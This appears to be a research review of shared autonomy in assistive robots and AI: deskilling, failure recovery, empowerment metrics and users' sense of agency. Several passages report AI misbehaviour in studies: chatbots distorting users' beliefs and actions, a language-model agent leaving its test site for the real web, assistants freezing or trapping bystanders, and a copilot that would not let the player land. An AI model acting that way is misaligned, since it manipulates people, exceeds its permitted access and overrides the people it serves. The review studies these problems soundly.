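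Loss of skill may explain the drop, but the study had no comparison centres that never introduced AI, so it cannot rule out other changes that happened at the same time. The doctors may have been more rushed, because the centres performed 1,382 examinations in the later period (734 of them with AI), up from 795. The patients may also have differed, though the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

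In the later period, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations with AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before. Either they had lost more skill than the AI made up for, or something else had lowered detection in both groups.

The study also doesn't show whether the doctors lost skill or just changed their habits. A doctor who has got used to the marks may search less thoroughly on a day without them and might return to normal after a reminder, whereas one who has become worse at recognising adenomas would need retraining. To find out which happened, researchers would have to withdraw the AI for longer and see how quickly detection recovered. The results come from experienced doctors, so they don't show what happens to trainees who learn with AI from the start.

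### The failure rate at which the gain disappears

Suppose a robot arm comes in two versions. One suggests a grasp and waits for approval, while the other carries out the grasp by itself. When the software has read the situation correctly, the suggesting arm succeeds 80% of the time and the acting arm 95%. When the software is wrong, users of the suggesting arm rescue the task 70% of the time, because they were checking it anyway. Users of the acting arm rescue it only 30% of the time. (All four figures are invented.)

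If *f* is the share of tasks in which the software is wrong, the overall success rates are:

suggesting arm = 0.80 × (1 − *f*) + 0.70 × *f*

acting arm = 0.95 × (1 − *f*) + 0.30 × *f*

| Software wrong in | Suggesting arm succeeds | Acting arm succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of tasks | 79.9% | 94.4% |
| 10% | 79.0% | 88.5% |
| 27.3% | 77.3% | 77.3% |
| 40% | 76.0% | 69.0% |

The acting arm gains 15 points when the software is right and loses 40 when it is wrong. The gains and losses cancel out when the software's error rate, *f*, is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.40), or about 27%. Few people would keep an arm that was wrong so often, so on these figures the acting arm is the better choice in practice. Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee estimated a similar threshold of 16% for aggressive help from a robot, but measured the loss in time.

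But this calculation treats every failure as equally bad. An ordinary failure may mean the arm misses the cup and the user has to try again, while an unrecovered software error may mean hot coffee in the user's lap. If an unrecovered error is *k* times as bad as an ordinary failure, the balance point becomes 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.40*k*). At *k* = 10, the gain disappears once the software is wrong in 3.6% of tasks. At *k* = 100, it disappears at 0.37%, or about one task in 270. The same loss of recovery can therefore matter little for an arm that picks up foam cups but outweigh the gain from autonomy for one that handles boiling water.

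The balance point also moves if people get worse at recovering from failures as failures become rarer. Bainbridge thought that the most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators have the least practice. Better software still usually doesn't make things worse overall. Suppose the acting arm's error rate falls from 10% of tasks to 5%, and its users, who used to miss 70% of the errors they needed to recover from, become so out of practice that they never rescue the task. Unrecovered errors still fall from 7% of tasks to 5%. Recovery cannot get worse than zero, so in this example any cut in the error rate of more than 30% reduces the number of unrecovered errors. The exception is when each unrecovered error does more harm, for instance because the user no longer notices it and lets it run on.

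### Designs that protect recovery

The most direct protection is to leave part of the decision to the human. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared pilots' performance by hand, with partial automation and with full automation. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot decided when to release the weapon. Pilots tracked more accurately with either form of automation than by hand, but they responded faster on a monitoring task with partial automation than with full. Leaving them the last step kept them more alert while still improving their tracking.

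A prosthesis user has to make an effort for each approval, because it takes a muscle signal. It would make sense to require approval only where a mistake would be serious, such as before the hand lets go of a full cup, and to let the hand shape its fingers without approval.

The assistant can also keep the user's commands active throughout the movement. Petrova notes that with earlier assisted hands, the user often started a grasp and the computer then took over completely. To recover from an error, the user would first have to get control back. Users of the Utah hand are already controlling the grasp when something goes wrong, and the slip controller gives control back as soon as the user tenses a muscle. Both designs spare the user the extra step of regaining control, but neither preserves the skill the user needs once in control.

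Bainbridge recommended regular practice to prevent the loss of skill, either by running the process by hand for a short period in every shift or by using a simulator. The colonoscopy study suggests that practice alone may not be enough. After the doctors began using AI, they still performed 47% of their examinations without it, but detection in those examinations fell. They may have lost skill despite getting about half their usual practice. Or their habits may have changed, in which case more practice of the same kind might not help, and they would need to know how they were doing without the AI.

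People can also practise handling failures. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis trained participants by letting the automation fail beforehand, so the lumberjack effect describes people who were unprepared for their first failure. A therapist could easily provide such training for a bionic hand by covering a sensor during a fitting session and asking the user to pick up a cup.

The evidence that better displays help is mixed. Belsare and colleagues found that showing users a robot's inferred goal helped them correct it. Onnasch and colleagues found no similar benefit across their experiments, though they had too little data to rule one out. Recovering from a failure also takes more than knowing that it has happened. In the driving simulator, steering got worse after obvious failures as well as silent ones.

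## Does more autonomy widen or narrow the human's options?

A kitchen robot that always brings tea does its job perfectly whenever its owner wants tea. A better robot might also make coffee, soup and juice, and choose among the four based on the time of day and what its owner usually has. The pair can now produce four results instead of one, but if nothing the owner says or does changes which one arrives, the owner has no more influence than before.

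The pair's range is the set of results the two parties can produce together, and the director's range is the set of results the director's own choices can bring about. More autonomy can widen the pair's range while leaving the director's range unchanged or even shrinking it. For example, if the robot correctly guesses which drink its owner wants 90% of the time, the owner usually gets the right drink without choosing anything. A test that only checks whether the right drink arrived can't detect whether the owner's choices affected the result.

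### Influence in bits

Empowerment puts a number on the director's range. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, defined it by treating an agent's actions as messages sent into the world, and asking how much information can get through. The calculation uses mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here A is the sequence of actions a person takes and S is the state of the world afterwards. H(S) is an observer's uncertainty, in bits, about the final state when they don't know what the person did, and H(S | A) is their uncertainty when they do. If n final states are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ n bits.

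Suppose someone in a powered wheelchair makes three left-or-right choices, and the eight possible sequences are equally likely. A given sequence always leads to the same room, so H(S | A), the uncertainty about the room once the sequence is known, is zero. The same number of sequences leads to each room.

| Rooms the person can reach | Sequences leading to each room | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 bits |
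| 2 | 4 | 1 bit |
| 4 | 2 | 2 bits |
| 8 | 1 | 3 bits |

The top row is the robot that always brings tea. All eight sequences are still available, but they make no difference.

The subtraction matters when results are unreliable. If there are two rooms and the chair goes to the wrong one 10% of the time, the person has 0.53 bits of influence instead of 1. If it goes to the wrong room half the time, they have no influence. A robot that picks among four drinks equally often, whatever its owner does, produces 2 bits of variety, none of which comes from the owner.

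The figure also depends on how far ahead one looks. If the user of a hand with 24 grips can reach three of them within one second and all 24 within ten, the figure is 1.6 bits over one second and 4.6 bits over ten.

### What people could do and what they do

The table assumes that all eight sequences are equally likely. Klyubin and colleagues instead take the maximum over all the ways a person could choose their actions. Suppose five of the sequences lead to the kitchen and the other three lead to one other room each. Choosing sequences at random gives about 1.5 bits, but visiting the four rooms equally often gives 2 bits, which is the maximum, so the person's empowerment is 2 bits. *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), a later article by the same group, describes empowerment as the options "available and visible" to an organism, so a change that the organism could never sense doesn't count.

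This maximum is hard to compute when there are many possible actions, and it depends on what would happen if people behaved in ways nobody has observed. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses "effective" empowerment, which is the mutual information given how the person actually behaves with the assistant.

Both versions can mislead. Effective empowerment is zero for someone who always goes to the kitchen, even if every door in the building is open. The maximum can overstate a person's options, since it counts all 24 grips of a hand whose owner has learned only three.

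The same quantity can also help design the controls themselves. In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) train interfaces to increase the mutual information between a user's commands and the changes those commands cause. An interface trained only to make commands consistent might frustrate people until they gave the same command every time. Training for mutual information rules this out, because a command that never varies carries no information.

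### Help without guessing the goal

An assistant that infers its user's goal can infer the wrong one. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) tried to avoid this by having the assistant increase the person's empowerment instead. In their example, a robot controls four doors, and the person wants to go through door C. A robot that infers the person's goal opens B by mistake. A robot that increases empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because the person can't fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C.

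In this method, the assistant learns by trial and error from a reward with two parts. One covers general requirements, such as avoiding collisions, and the other is an estimate of the person's empowerment multiplied by a weight. In a simple grid world, the software calculates the estimate by simulating 1,000 random sequences of moves, counting the different final arrangements, and taking the logarithm of that count.

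A simulated person in this grid world tried to reach a goal square but could not move the heavy blocks in the way. The assistant could move the blocks but did not know the goal. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with the person starting in the centre, blocked on all four sides.

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.6 |
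| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from all squares | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The goal-inferring assistants failed when they pushed a block onto the real goal. The person then stopped beside the block and waited, which gave the assistant no further evidence, so both stayed stuck. The empowerment assistant took longer but did not get stuck. But Du and colleagues acknowledge that inferring the goal worked better when the assistant had a short, correct list of goals.

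This assistant is highly autonomous, since it moves blocks without any instruction, but it gives the person more options. The kitchen robot acts on its own just as much and leaves its owner with nothing to decide. The amount of autonomy matters less here than whether the assistant uses it to make more options available or to choose one itself.

Du and colleagues also tested the idea with 20 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a difficult game in which players land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could change the player's commands but could not see the flags. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one that also received an empowerment bonus. The second copilot kept the craft slower and steadier. Players' comments suggest that they lost some sideways control, so the copilot narrowed what they could do from moment to moment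 but made it easier to land where they wanted.

The bonus in this game was only a rough substitute for empowerment. The software simulated ten random flights from the current position and measured how widely their end points spread. The spread would also be wide if random wind were blowing the craft about, even though the pilot would then have little influence. Du and colleagues note that their shortcut assumes noise is low and uniform everywhere.

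Counting random outcomes also works poorly in larger worlds. Myers and colleagues replaced it with two learned forecasts of where things will end up, one that takes the person's latest action into account and one that doesn't. The assistant earns a reward when knowing the action improves the forecast. If the forecast without the action gives a 25% chance of ending up in the kitchen, and the forecast that includes the person's last push on the joystick gives 100%, the reward is log₂ (1 / 0.25), or 2 bits. The software collects experience, updates both forecasts, adjusts the assistant's behaviour, and repeats.

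In a grid world with two blocks, this method eventually did about as well as Du's, though it learned more slowly. With more blocks, it did much better, while Du's method did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

Myers and colleagues also tested their assistant in *Overcooked*, a video game about two cooks sharing a kitchen, using a program that imitated human players in place of a person. Their assistant did best in all three kitchens. In the most cramped one it scored 91, compared with 39 for an assistant that inferred the cook's reward and 69 for a random one. In the other two, the reward-inferring assistant did about as well as the random one. That makes it a weak baseline, so these scores don't show that inferring goals is a bad approach in general.

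Unlike an assistant that simply tries to finish the soup, this one waited until the cook had put an onion in an empty pot, then added another to the same pot. Topping up a nearby pot that was almost full would have been quicker, but adding to the cook's pot gave the cook's choice more effect.

Myers and colleagues also proved that more effective empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum for a person's average success over the long run, provided that the person can reach every state and their possible goals are spread evenly over all states. The guarantee covers the average over all those goals, so it offers little assurance to someone with one particular goal.

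### Writing only the obvious part

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest the next piece of code to programmers. These assistants often start well but then continue past a point where the programmer had a decision to make.

Their solution is to train the assistant to write only what is predictable. They take existing programs, cut each one at a random point, and have a language model estimate how likely each following word was. Suppose the next four words have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.05. The first three together have a probability of 0.77, and all four have 0.04. If the threshold for the combined probability is 0.5, the assistant learns to write three words and stop. They reason that predictable text carries little information, so programmers lose little influence by leaving it to the assistant.

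Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained version of the same model that could write up to 20 word fragments at a time. Neither they nor the researchers knew which was which. Fourteen preferred the trained assistant. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the untrained version, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. But the trained assistant also made fewer suggestions (208 per person against 333), and its suggestions were about half as long, so people may have liked being interrupted less.

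Simulations suggest that brevity is not the whole explanation. The method led to more solved problems than assistants that always made short suggestions when another language model played the programmer. All the tests used programming puzzles, which have a clear right answer. In everyday work, a predictable line can still be an important decision, such as a commonly copied setting that is wrong for the program at hand.

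Assistants that talk with users can also change what those users want to do. If a chatbot persuades someone to quit their job, the person's decision still determines the outcome, so their empowerment is unchanged. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for this other kind of disempowerment in real chatbot conversations. It found that 0.048% of them had distorted a user's view of reality and 0.018% had distorted a user's actions. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 48,000 and 18,000 conversations. These rates can't be converted into bits, and a high empowerment score in bits would not rule out such cases.

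### Options a person wants to close

People often want things that leave them with fewer options. Myers and colleagues point out that a family with a new baby has fewer places it can go on holiday, but an assistant shouldn't discourage people from having children for that reason. A similar problem appeared on a small scale in *Lunar Lander*, where the copilot hovered and would not let the player land when Du and colleagues set the weight on empowerment too high. They attribute this to an excessive preference for stability, but the empowerment measure itself would also lead us to expect it, because a craft can reach more places from the air than after it lands.

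Part of the objection can be answered. Some commitments close options now and open more later, as medical training does, and an assistant that looks far enough ahead will count those later options. A designer can also apply the measure only to what the assistant does on its own initiative, so that only the director may choose to close options.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, answer more systematically by listing the goals a person might have and calculating how likely the person is to attain each one. An assistant scores lower if it prevents the person from attaining a listed goal, such as having a child. Heitzig and Potham predict that such an assistant would ask for confirmation before carrying out an irreversible command, but would eventually obey. In their example, the person gives the wrong command 10% of the time, and the assistant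 asks once. The results are mathematical, and no experiment has tested them so far.

Their measure also accounts for human error, which maximum empowerment does not. If p is the chance of attaining a goal, a person's power is log₂ of the sum of p² over all goals. Someone who is certain to attain whichever of four goals they choose has 2 bits, as in the wheelchair example. Someone with a 50% chance of attaining each of the four has 0 bits, the same as someone who can attain just one goal with certainty.

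Under this measure, a longer menu is not always better, because people choose wrongly more often from a long one. But the menu that scores highest can still lead to surprisingly many errors. Suppose a person is 25 times as likely to pick the grip they want as any particular wrong one. They would be right 96% of the time with a menu of two grips, but only 52% of the time with a menu of 24, which has the highest score. Replacing p² with p⁴ in the formula puts more weight on reliability and reduces the highest-scoring menu to eight grips, from which they would be right 78% of the time. Someone has to decide how much a wrong grip matters, because that can't be worked out from the formula.

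A harder problem is that bits don't reflect what the options are worth. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, give the example of job offers, where one good offer can be better than several poor ones. Yet three poor offers amount to 1.6 bits and one good offer to zero. Similarly, someone with a prosthetic hand who can reach three grips within a second has 1.6 bits over that second, whether those grips are their favourites or ones they never use. An assistant that moves the favourites to the top of the list helps the user without changing the number of bits.

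Song and colleagues measured language-model agents' own influence while using websites. On three of the four kinds of site, models with more influence also did better at their tasks. But one model's influence score was high partly because it left the test site for the real web in 40% of its attempts on a copy of Reddit. In a customer-service test that all the models mostly failed, the smallest models had the highest influence scores because they made up invalid commands and received a wide variety of error messages.

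To account for how much options are worth to a person, an assistant needs some knowledge of what that person wants, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary. Du and colleagues suggest combining empowerment with inference about the person's goals, and Heitzig and Potham suggest giving more weight to goals that the person is likely to have. An assistant could then clear obstacles while it is unsure of the goal and help more directly once the goal is clear, but this would bring back some of the risk of guessing wrong.

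### People the assistant does not serve

An assistant can widen one person's options by narrowing someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this in small grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant that served only the user. They compared the bystander's effective empowerment under a trained assistant with its level under one that acted at random. If it was lower under the trained assistant, they counted the bystander as disempowered.

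This differs from asking which places the bystander can still reach. If the assistant carries the bystander to the kitchen every day, the kitchen remains reachable, but the bystander's actions no longer determine whether they get there.

Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities. In each layout, they trained one assistant to increase the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost influence.

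| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

More capable assistants did not always do more harm. Among those trained to increase empowerment, the rate of harm fell from 56% to 31% when the assistant could move any box, perhaps because it had more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way. The ability to freeze the bystander greatly increased harm when the assistant inferred the user's goal, but not when it increased empowerment. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistant's calculations already included random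 movement by the bystander, so it had less to gain from freezing them.

The bystander lost influence in different ways. An assistant that could only push boxes sometimes pushed one towards the bystander's goal, could not pull it back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because freeing them did nothing for the user. The second case counts as disempowerment only because the baseline is a random assistant, which might free the bystander by accident. If the baseline were an assistant that did nothing, there would be no loss. The definition also counts any loss, however small, so the rates near 50% are harder to interpret than the 96% rate.

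Yang and colleagues also proved when such a loss must occur. A trade-off here is an action that increases the user's influence and reduces the bystander's by at least some fixed amount. If a trained assistant makes ten more trade-offs than the random one, and each reduces the bystander's influence by at least 0.2 bits, the bystander loses at least 2 bits. If everything else the assistant does can restore at most 1.5 bits, the bystander ends up at least 0.5 bits worse off. The proof is mostly arithmetic and can't predict how many trade-offs an assistant will make, but it explains why the same layout can be harmless with one assistant and harmful with another.

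An obvious remedy is to have the assistant increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's influence rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals.

Maximising a sum can also justify taking everything from one person. If the user and the bystander have 1 bit each, giving the user 3 bits and the bystander none raises the total from 2 to 3. Heitzig and Potham combine people's power with a formula that gives more weight to whoever has least. When the formula's inequality-aversion parameter is 1, no gain for the user makes up for the bystander losing their last bit. Both approaches require the assistant to know what each bystander can do. Yang and colleagues think this may be unrealistic when there are several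 bystanders.

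## Do people feel in control, and how much autonomy do they want?

A person can have several bits of influence over a robot arm and still feel that it moves by itself, or have almost none and feel in charge. Collier and colleagues warn that people who feel little control over an assistive device may misuse it or give it up, so designers have reason to care about the feeling as well as the influence. In some experiments, people gladly traded the feeling of control for convenience, while in others they did more work to keep it.

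### How the feeling arises

People rarely notice that they feel in control, but according to *From action intentions to action effects*, they do notice when they lose that feeling, for instance because an action doesn't have the intended effect.

*What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* (Moore, 2016) describes the comparator model, which explains the sense of agency as a by-product of how the brain controls movement. To reach for a cup, the brain turns the goal into a command to the muscles. It also predicts what the movement will look and feel like, because relying on sensory feedback to detect every error would be too slow. When the feedback arrives, the brain compares it with the prediction. If the two match, the movement feels like the person's own, but if they clearly differ, it feels as if something else interfered.

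An assistant that alters a person's movement can create a mismatch between what they expect and what happens. It can also remove a mismatch if the person's own signals are so unreliable that the device seldom does what they expect.

The main rival is the theory of apparent mental causation, which gives inference a larger role. Roughly, people conclude that they caused something if they thought about it just before it happened and see no other likely cause. On this account, a user could believe they caused a grasp that the software mostly carried out.

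Researchers measure the sense of agency in two ways. Questionnaires ask people how much they felt in control, which *How aging shapes our sense of agency* calls a judgement of agency. The more basic feeling of agency is harder to ask about, so researchers use an illusion called intentional binding. When people cause something with a voluntary movement, the time between the movement and its effect seems shorter to them than it is. If a tone follows a key press by 300 milliseconds, someone who chose to press the key might estimate 240 (an invented figure). Researchers treat a stronger illusion as a sign of a stronger feeling of agency.

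Direct and indirect measures of the sense of agency both have weaknesses. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* warns that answers to direct questions may reflect what people think the researcher wants to hear. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, mention doubts about whether the indirect measures predict how users get on with a system.

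Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) used both measures in an early experiment on automation, reported in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) describe the procedure in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*. Participants supervised an aircraft in a simulator. When the screen warned of a conflict, they chose a new heading, entered it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it. They then estimated how long after the button press the feedback on their success had arrived. Across four levels of automation, the more of this procedure the system took over, the longer the interval seemed. The estimates were also related to participants' explicit judgements of agency, so the finding doesn't depend on one imperfect measure.

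### A robot arm with a dial

Collier and colleagues tested a finer division of work by varying α, how much the robot contributes to the arm's direction of movement. The 24 participants came from a university research pool, and most were under 30.

In the first part, the researchers set α without telling participants its value. Each participant guided the arm to a small can ten times, in five pairs. After the second attempt in each pair, they rated four statements on a five-point scale, including one that the arm had moved as if obeying their will.

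All four ratings fell as α rose from 0 to 1. Ratings of neighbouring settings differed more clearly in the middle of the range than at either end. Participants could usually tell apart two settings that differed by 0.2 or more, but most thought settings that differed by 0.1 were equal.

Participants tended to report more agency when the arm took a longer path to the can, with a correlation of 0.52. Collier and colleagues interpret this as a possible trade-off between feeling in control and performing well. The correlation is limited evidence for that trade-off. The robot's own command always follows the shortest path, so a higher α almost inevitably shortens the route, and it also lowers the ratings. Path length and ratings would therefore be correlated even if participants didn't mind short paths. In some attempts with a high α, the arm took a nearly ideal path and the participant's average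 rating was still above neutral.

In the second part, participants set α themselves with a dial that always started at 0.5. The average setting was at or near 0.5 in 54% of the 192 attempts, around 1 for 20% of attempts, and 0 for 5%. In two thirds of the attempts, participants didn't touch the dial once the arm was moving.

The even split may not reflect what people want. Participants may have left the dial alone because turning it while steering takes attention, and Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the starting value may have influenced them. The attempts at the extremes are better evidence of preference, because participants had to turn the dial to reach those settings. They chose full assistance about four times as often as none, although it gave them the weakest sense of agency. The researchers had told them that speed didn't matter, so they weren't simply trying to finish sooner.

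### Estimating lost control as it happens

A questionnaire comes too late for the robot to change its behaviour. Collier and colleagues therefore propose a measure that software can calculate continuously: the disagreement angle, which is the angle between the direction the user pushes the joystick and the direction the arm moves. It follows the comparator model and uses the joystick command to represent what the user expects.

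The angle depends on both α and how far apart the two parties' commands are. The table shows the angle for two commands of equal strength.

| Robot's share (α) | Angle if the commands are 90° apart | Angle if the commands are 20° apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0° |
| 0.25 | 18° | 5° |
| 0.5 | 45° | 10° |
| 0.75 | 72° | 15° |
| 1 | 90° | 20° |

By this measure, a user who roughly agrees with the robot loses less at α = 1 than a user who strongly disagrees loses at α = 0.5. A robot could average the angle over the last few seconds and reduce its share whenever the average got too high.

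In Collier's data, large average angles mostly occurred in attempts that participants rated below neutral. *The effects of prediction errors and movement speed on pseudo-haptic sensations* (Suzuishi, Shinada and colleagues, 2026) provides further support. Its 23 participants steered a cursor along a wavy path with a mouse, while software blended the direction of their movement with that of someone else's recorded movement. Ratings of control fell sharply as the participant's share dropped from 100% to 75% and then 50%. Slowing the cursor had little effect overall. A mismatch in direction therefore seems to matter more than one in speed, although the recorded movements interfered with participants' steering rather than helping it.

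The weak point is the assumption that the joystick command shows what the user expects. If a tremor pushes the joystick sideways and the robot keeps the arm on course, the angle is large although the arm is doing what the user wanted. The measure would then cause the robot to withdraw help from someone who needs it. It also misses the opposite problem, since a user who gives up and lets the robot decide produces an angle close to zero.

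### When the least help gives little control

A user with a joystick can still control the arm at α = 0. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026) studied people whose control signals were much worse than a joystick's. Thirty able-bodied participants worked in pairs in a simulated kitchen, each controlling one robot. Each pair had ten minutes to serve each person a particular meal and drink.

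Participants selected items on the screen by looking at them, and chose between two options by imagining a movement to the left or right. Electrodes on the scalp picked up the resulting brain signals. If the software misread a choice, participants could cancel it by clenching their jaw. Each pair tried three levels of autonomy in random order.

| | Assisted teleoperation | Shared autonomy | Full automation |
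|---|---|---|---|
| Driving the robot | User steers by gaze | User picks a destination by gaze | Robot does it |
| Choosing what to do | Object by gaze, action by brain signal | Object by gaze, action by brain signal | Meal and drink by brain signal |
| If the robot fails to pick up or place an item | User makes both selections again | Robot retries once, then user selects again | Robot keeps retrying |
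| Pairs that succeeded | 2 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Average completion time | 483 seconds | 425 seconds | 151 seconds |

Participants generally preferred full automation. They found it easier to use and less demanding than either of the other levels.

The results for sense of agency are less clear. In Douglas and colleagues' detailed results, shared autonomy scored highest and full automation lowest on questions about feeling in control. The overall difference among the three levels of autonomy was barely significant (p = 0.046), and no two levels differed significantly from each other. Scores on questions about feeling helpless did not differ significantly. These results don't support the statement in the paper's introduction that assisted teleoperation scored significantly worst.

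The low score for full automation fits Collier's result, as far as it goes. Surprisingly, though, the users who decided most did not feel most in control. Noisy brain signals are a likely reason. In tests on recorded signals, the software identified the imagined movement correctly 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants using assisted teleoperation nominally had the most authority, but ten of the 15 pairs ran out of time. When a robot misinterprets a command, its action doesn't match what the user intended, just as when it overrides the command.

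Part of the difference between the levels comes from how the robot handles failed attempts, not from who decides. When the robot fumbled a pot under assisted teleoperation, the user had to select the pot again and get another brain signal through, whereas under full automation the robot tried again on its own. A designer could easily let the robot retry at every level, which would probably make assisted teleoperation less exhausting without taking any decisions away from the user.

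The task was also easy to automate fully. There were only two meals and two drinks, and the researchers had programmed the steps for serving each of them in advance. They also assigned each participant a meal and a drink at every level. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which people felt more agency the more alternatives they had. People fetching an assigned meal have little reason to miss the choices that full automation removes.

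The participants also didn't have to live with the errors. No pair ran out of time under full automation, so all five failures must have been deliveries of the wrong item. That matters much more to someone who depends on the robot for dinner than to an able-bodied participant in a simulation. Douglas and colleagues suspect that people with severe impairments would care more about keeping control, and caution that full automation might have done better if users had chosen their meals by gaze.

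### Help that feels like one's own

Assistance can also strengthen the sense of agency, as Ueda and colleagues found when a computer secretly corrected people's cursor movements. *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* (Davis, Abbott and Stuart, 2025) cites similar findings. In one, people took credit for the improvement even though they knew about the help.

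They suggest that this happens mainly when the controls are delayed or disturbed. People then can't easily tell from the movement itself whether they are in control, so they judge by how well the task went. When the controls work well, better results don't add to the feeling of control. This would explain why Collier's participants, who had a good joystick, did not feel more in control as their paths got shorter.

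*Affective Shared Autonomy* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found that people rated their control higher when they had help with a difficult task. Participants steered two robot arms at once to move blocks and test tubes, watching only a camera image. One group of ten had no help. A second group got help according to fixed rules about the task, and a third got it when software judged from their face, heart signals and arm movements that they were struggling. The help took over one arm completely while it was active, yet the groups with help rated their overall control at 6.5 and 7.4 out of 10, compared with 5.8 for the group without.

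The software that responded to emotions identified participants' states correctly only 26% of the time, so its responses to emotion may not explain the differences between the groups. The groups were also small, and Liang and colleagues did not test whether the differences could be due to chance. Participants with help felt they had mastered the tasks better, so they may have been rating their success as much as their control.

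The timing of help matters too. Davis and colleagues describe earlier experiments on braking a car and tapping a screen, in which help that arrived at around a person's own reaction time improved performance without a significant loss of agency. Participants couldn't feel the machine act, so they may have mistaken its action for their own. Users of a body-powered prosthesis would be less likely to make that mistake, because they open and close the hand by moving the opposite shoulder, which pulls on a cable, and they feel through the same cable what the hand is doing.

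Davis and colleagues gave 20 people without limb differences a shoulder harness that controlled a gripper on a screen. When an object began to slip, they had to stop it. In seven of the eight conditions, the gripper also closed by itself after a delay of 0 to 600 milliseconds. Participants' own median reaction time was 380 milliseconds.

When the gripper helped, participants felt most in control if the help came after 400 or 500 milliseconds. Some described it as natural or synchronous, although most could tell that the gripper was helping. But at every delay they felt less in control than with no help, so "agency-preserving" in the paper's title is too strong.

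The delays that felt best were also among the least useful. Immediate help shortened the slip by 25 cm on average, but help after 500 milliseconds shortened it by only 2.5 cm. The object on the screen was endlessly long, so participants could always catch it. A real cup falling from a table would reach the floor in about 400 milliseconds, so a reflex as fast as the one Matos and colleagues built is clearly better for catching it, even if the catch feels less like one's own. Delaying help to preserve that feeling makes more sense where a short delay does no harm.

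People can feel less in control with assistance even when they have adjusted it themselves. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), eleven people without walking problems wore a hip exoskeleton on a treadmill and used a thumbstick to adjust when its motors pushed and pulled their legs. They took 11 minutes on average to find a setting they liked. That setting cut the energy they used for walking by 17%, compared with wearing the exoskeleton without active assistance. But their sense of agency fell from 0.80 to 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the researchers had expected only a slight loss. Only one participant felt more in control with the assistance.

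The participants could choose the timing of the assistance but not its strength, which the researchers had fixed at about 17% of the hip's own peak torque. Some of them might have preferred a gentler push. They were also new to exoskeletons and had little time to learn what to expect from this one. Under the comparator model, choosing a setting doesn't immediately teach the body to predict the resulting push. Schäfer and colleagues think practice might restore some of the feeling of control, but they measured it only once, early in the session.

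### What people choose

People with disabilities have often preferred more control even when it meant more work, as in two studies that Collier and colleagues summarise. In *How autonomy impacts performance and satisfaction*, Kim and colleagues (2012) had people with spinal cord injuries use a robot arm for three weeks, with either manual control or full autonomy. Full autonomy took significantly less effort, but the average satisfaction score at the end was higher for manual control. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2020) asked people with mobility impairments about a robot that feeds its user. The participants tended to prefer versions that took more effort but left them more control.

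In a third study, *Human-in-the-loop optimization of shared autonomy in assistive robotics*, Gopinath and colleagues (2017) let users adjust how a robot arm combined their commands with its own. The users did not choose the settings that gave the best performance, even after trying them.

These results may differ from the preference for full automation in the simulated kitchen because the situations were very different. Kim's participants had three weeks to get good at manual control, and they had more reason than an able-bodied volunteer to value doing something for themselves. The kitchen users had a single session with a signal that barely worked. Still, these results don't show that disabled people always want an assistant to have less autonomy. *Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2026) concludes more cautiously from Bhattacharjee's study that preferences vary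 with comfort, predictability and the situation.

Preferences also depend on what could go wrong and on who else is involved. Yang and colleagues asked 21 people, aged 18 to 34 and recruited at an American university, about four versions of a household robot. The participants based their answers on descriptions and a video and did not use a robot. The table shows the sense of agency that the researchers' statistical model predicts for each version, on a scale from 1 to 5.

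| Robot | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|
| The user controls it remotely | 3.4 |
| It acts by itself, as the user has taught it | 2.5 |
| It acts by itself, as the manufacturer programmed it | 1.5 |
| A hired professional controls it remotely | 1.4, or 2.6 if the user trusts the professional |

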